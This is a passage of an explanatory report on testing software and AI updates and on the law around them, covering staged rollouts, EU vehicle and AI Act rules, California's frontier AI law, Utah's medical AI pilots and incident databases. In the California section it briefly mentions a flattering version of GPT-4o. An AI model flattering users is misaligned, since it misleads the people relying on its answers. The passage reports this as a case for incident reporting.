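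When an update fixes a safety defect, a company would find it hard to defend leaving some cars unrepaired for months to collect data. A staged release lets the company compare repaired and unrepaired cars for the few days or weeks before it offers the repair to every car. After that, the cars without the repair mostly belong to people who can't or won't install it, and who may drive differently from other owners. For updates that only add features, a company can keep a control group for much longer.

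A new version's faults can also affect the control group. If updated driverless taxis sent too many questions to remote assistants, the control group, which still runs the old software, would have to wait longer for answers too. Both groups would perform worse, so the difference between them would look small. Google therefore recommends setting fixed targets for the whole service as well as comparing versions.

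User reports can catch faults that nobody thought to measure, but they are noisy. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It later credited users who sent specific examples its engineers could reproduce. If a company recorded the software version with each complaint, it could compare complaint rates between versions. But users rarely complain about faults they like or can't see, so a drop in complaints is weak evidence that a product is safe.

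All of these methods work better when engineers change one thing at a time. Google strongly advises against running more than one such trial at once, because overlapping trials can affect each other's results. This limits how often a company can release updates. If every change needed a week to itself, a company could release only 52 a year, while some services release 20 a day. Companies therefore have to save long waits for the riskiest changes, as Anthropic now plans to do for those that might make Claude Code less intelligent. Engineers also need to test the finished update as a whole, because changes that were tested separately may interact.

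### What the law requires

In Europe, the main rule for vehicle software is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). It covers both wireless and workshop-installed updates. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates before it can get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. According to SecureWorld, the rule has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and more widely since July 2024.

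UL explains that manufacturers must identify which vehicles need an update, check that it is compatible with each vehicle's configuration, and work out whether it affects the type approval. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, describes the aim as software that "is and stays compliant". These checks should make a fault like Volvo's less likely, since it came from one combination of software and hardware, but a manufacturer could follow the process carefully and still miss it. The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the recall system deals with defects afterwards.

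The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for updates to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. If a company makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, it must assess the system again. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes planned in its original assessment are exempt, much like those in the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Companies must also monitor their systems in use. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two for the most widespread incidents.

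These duties are not yet in force. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says they did this partly so that companies would have the technical standards before the rules applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the amending law was published on July 24, 2026. General-purpose chatbots mostly come under a separate part of the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

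US states have taken narrower approaches. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes a loss of control that injures someone, but it probably would not have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o or the faults that made Claude less capable.

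Utah's terms are stricter but cover only the companies in its pilots. A company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. It must also stop the AI from acting alone and have physicians review everything again. This resembles a rollback, but people take over instead of an older version, so it works even if every earlier version has the same fault. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla's parent company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids terms of service that disclaim liability for medical harm. All parties must sign any change to the methods and safeguards in Nolla's proposal.

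### Is there a public record of AI updates?

No public body appears to keep a record of AI updates and their faults comparable to the recall data for vehicles and medical devices. The EU's planned public database will list high-risk systems rather than each update or incident. California will publish only anonymous summaries of incidents that developers report. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects cases of harm mostly from press coverage, so it misses faults that the press doesn't report.

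Driverless cars are better documented. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it has published data from those reports. The form asks for the software version, which could link a crash to an update, but companies can ask the agency to keep the version confidential. The order also covers only crashes, so most traffic violations go unreported under it.

Utah's pilots come closest for other kinds of AI. Companies send the state monthly reports on safety and performance, which the state has a legal duty to audit. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office also expects a public report each quarter. It should give the date the pilot entered each stage, the results that justified the move, and how often physicians disagreed with the AI compared with one another. The last comparison is especially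 useful because a 4 percent disagreement rate means little unless readers know how often two physicians would disagree about the same patients. But the report doesn't have to list software changes, so if the disagreement rate rose from one quarter to the next, readers couldn't tell whether an update had caused it.
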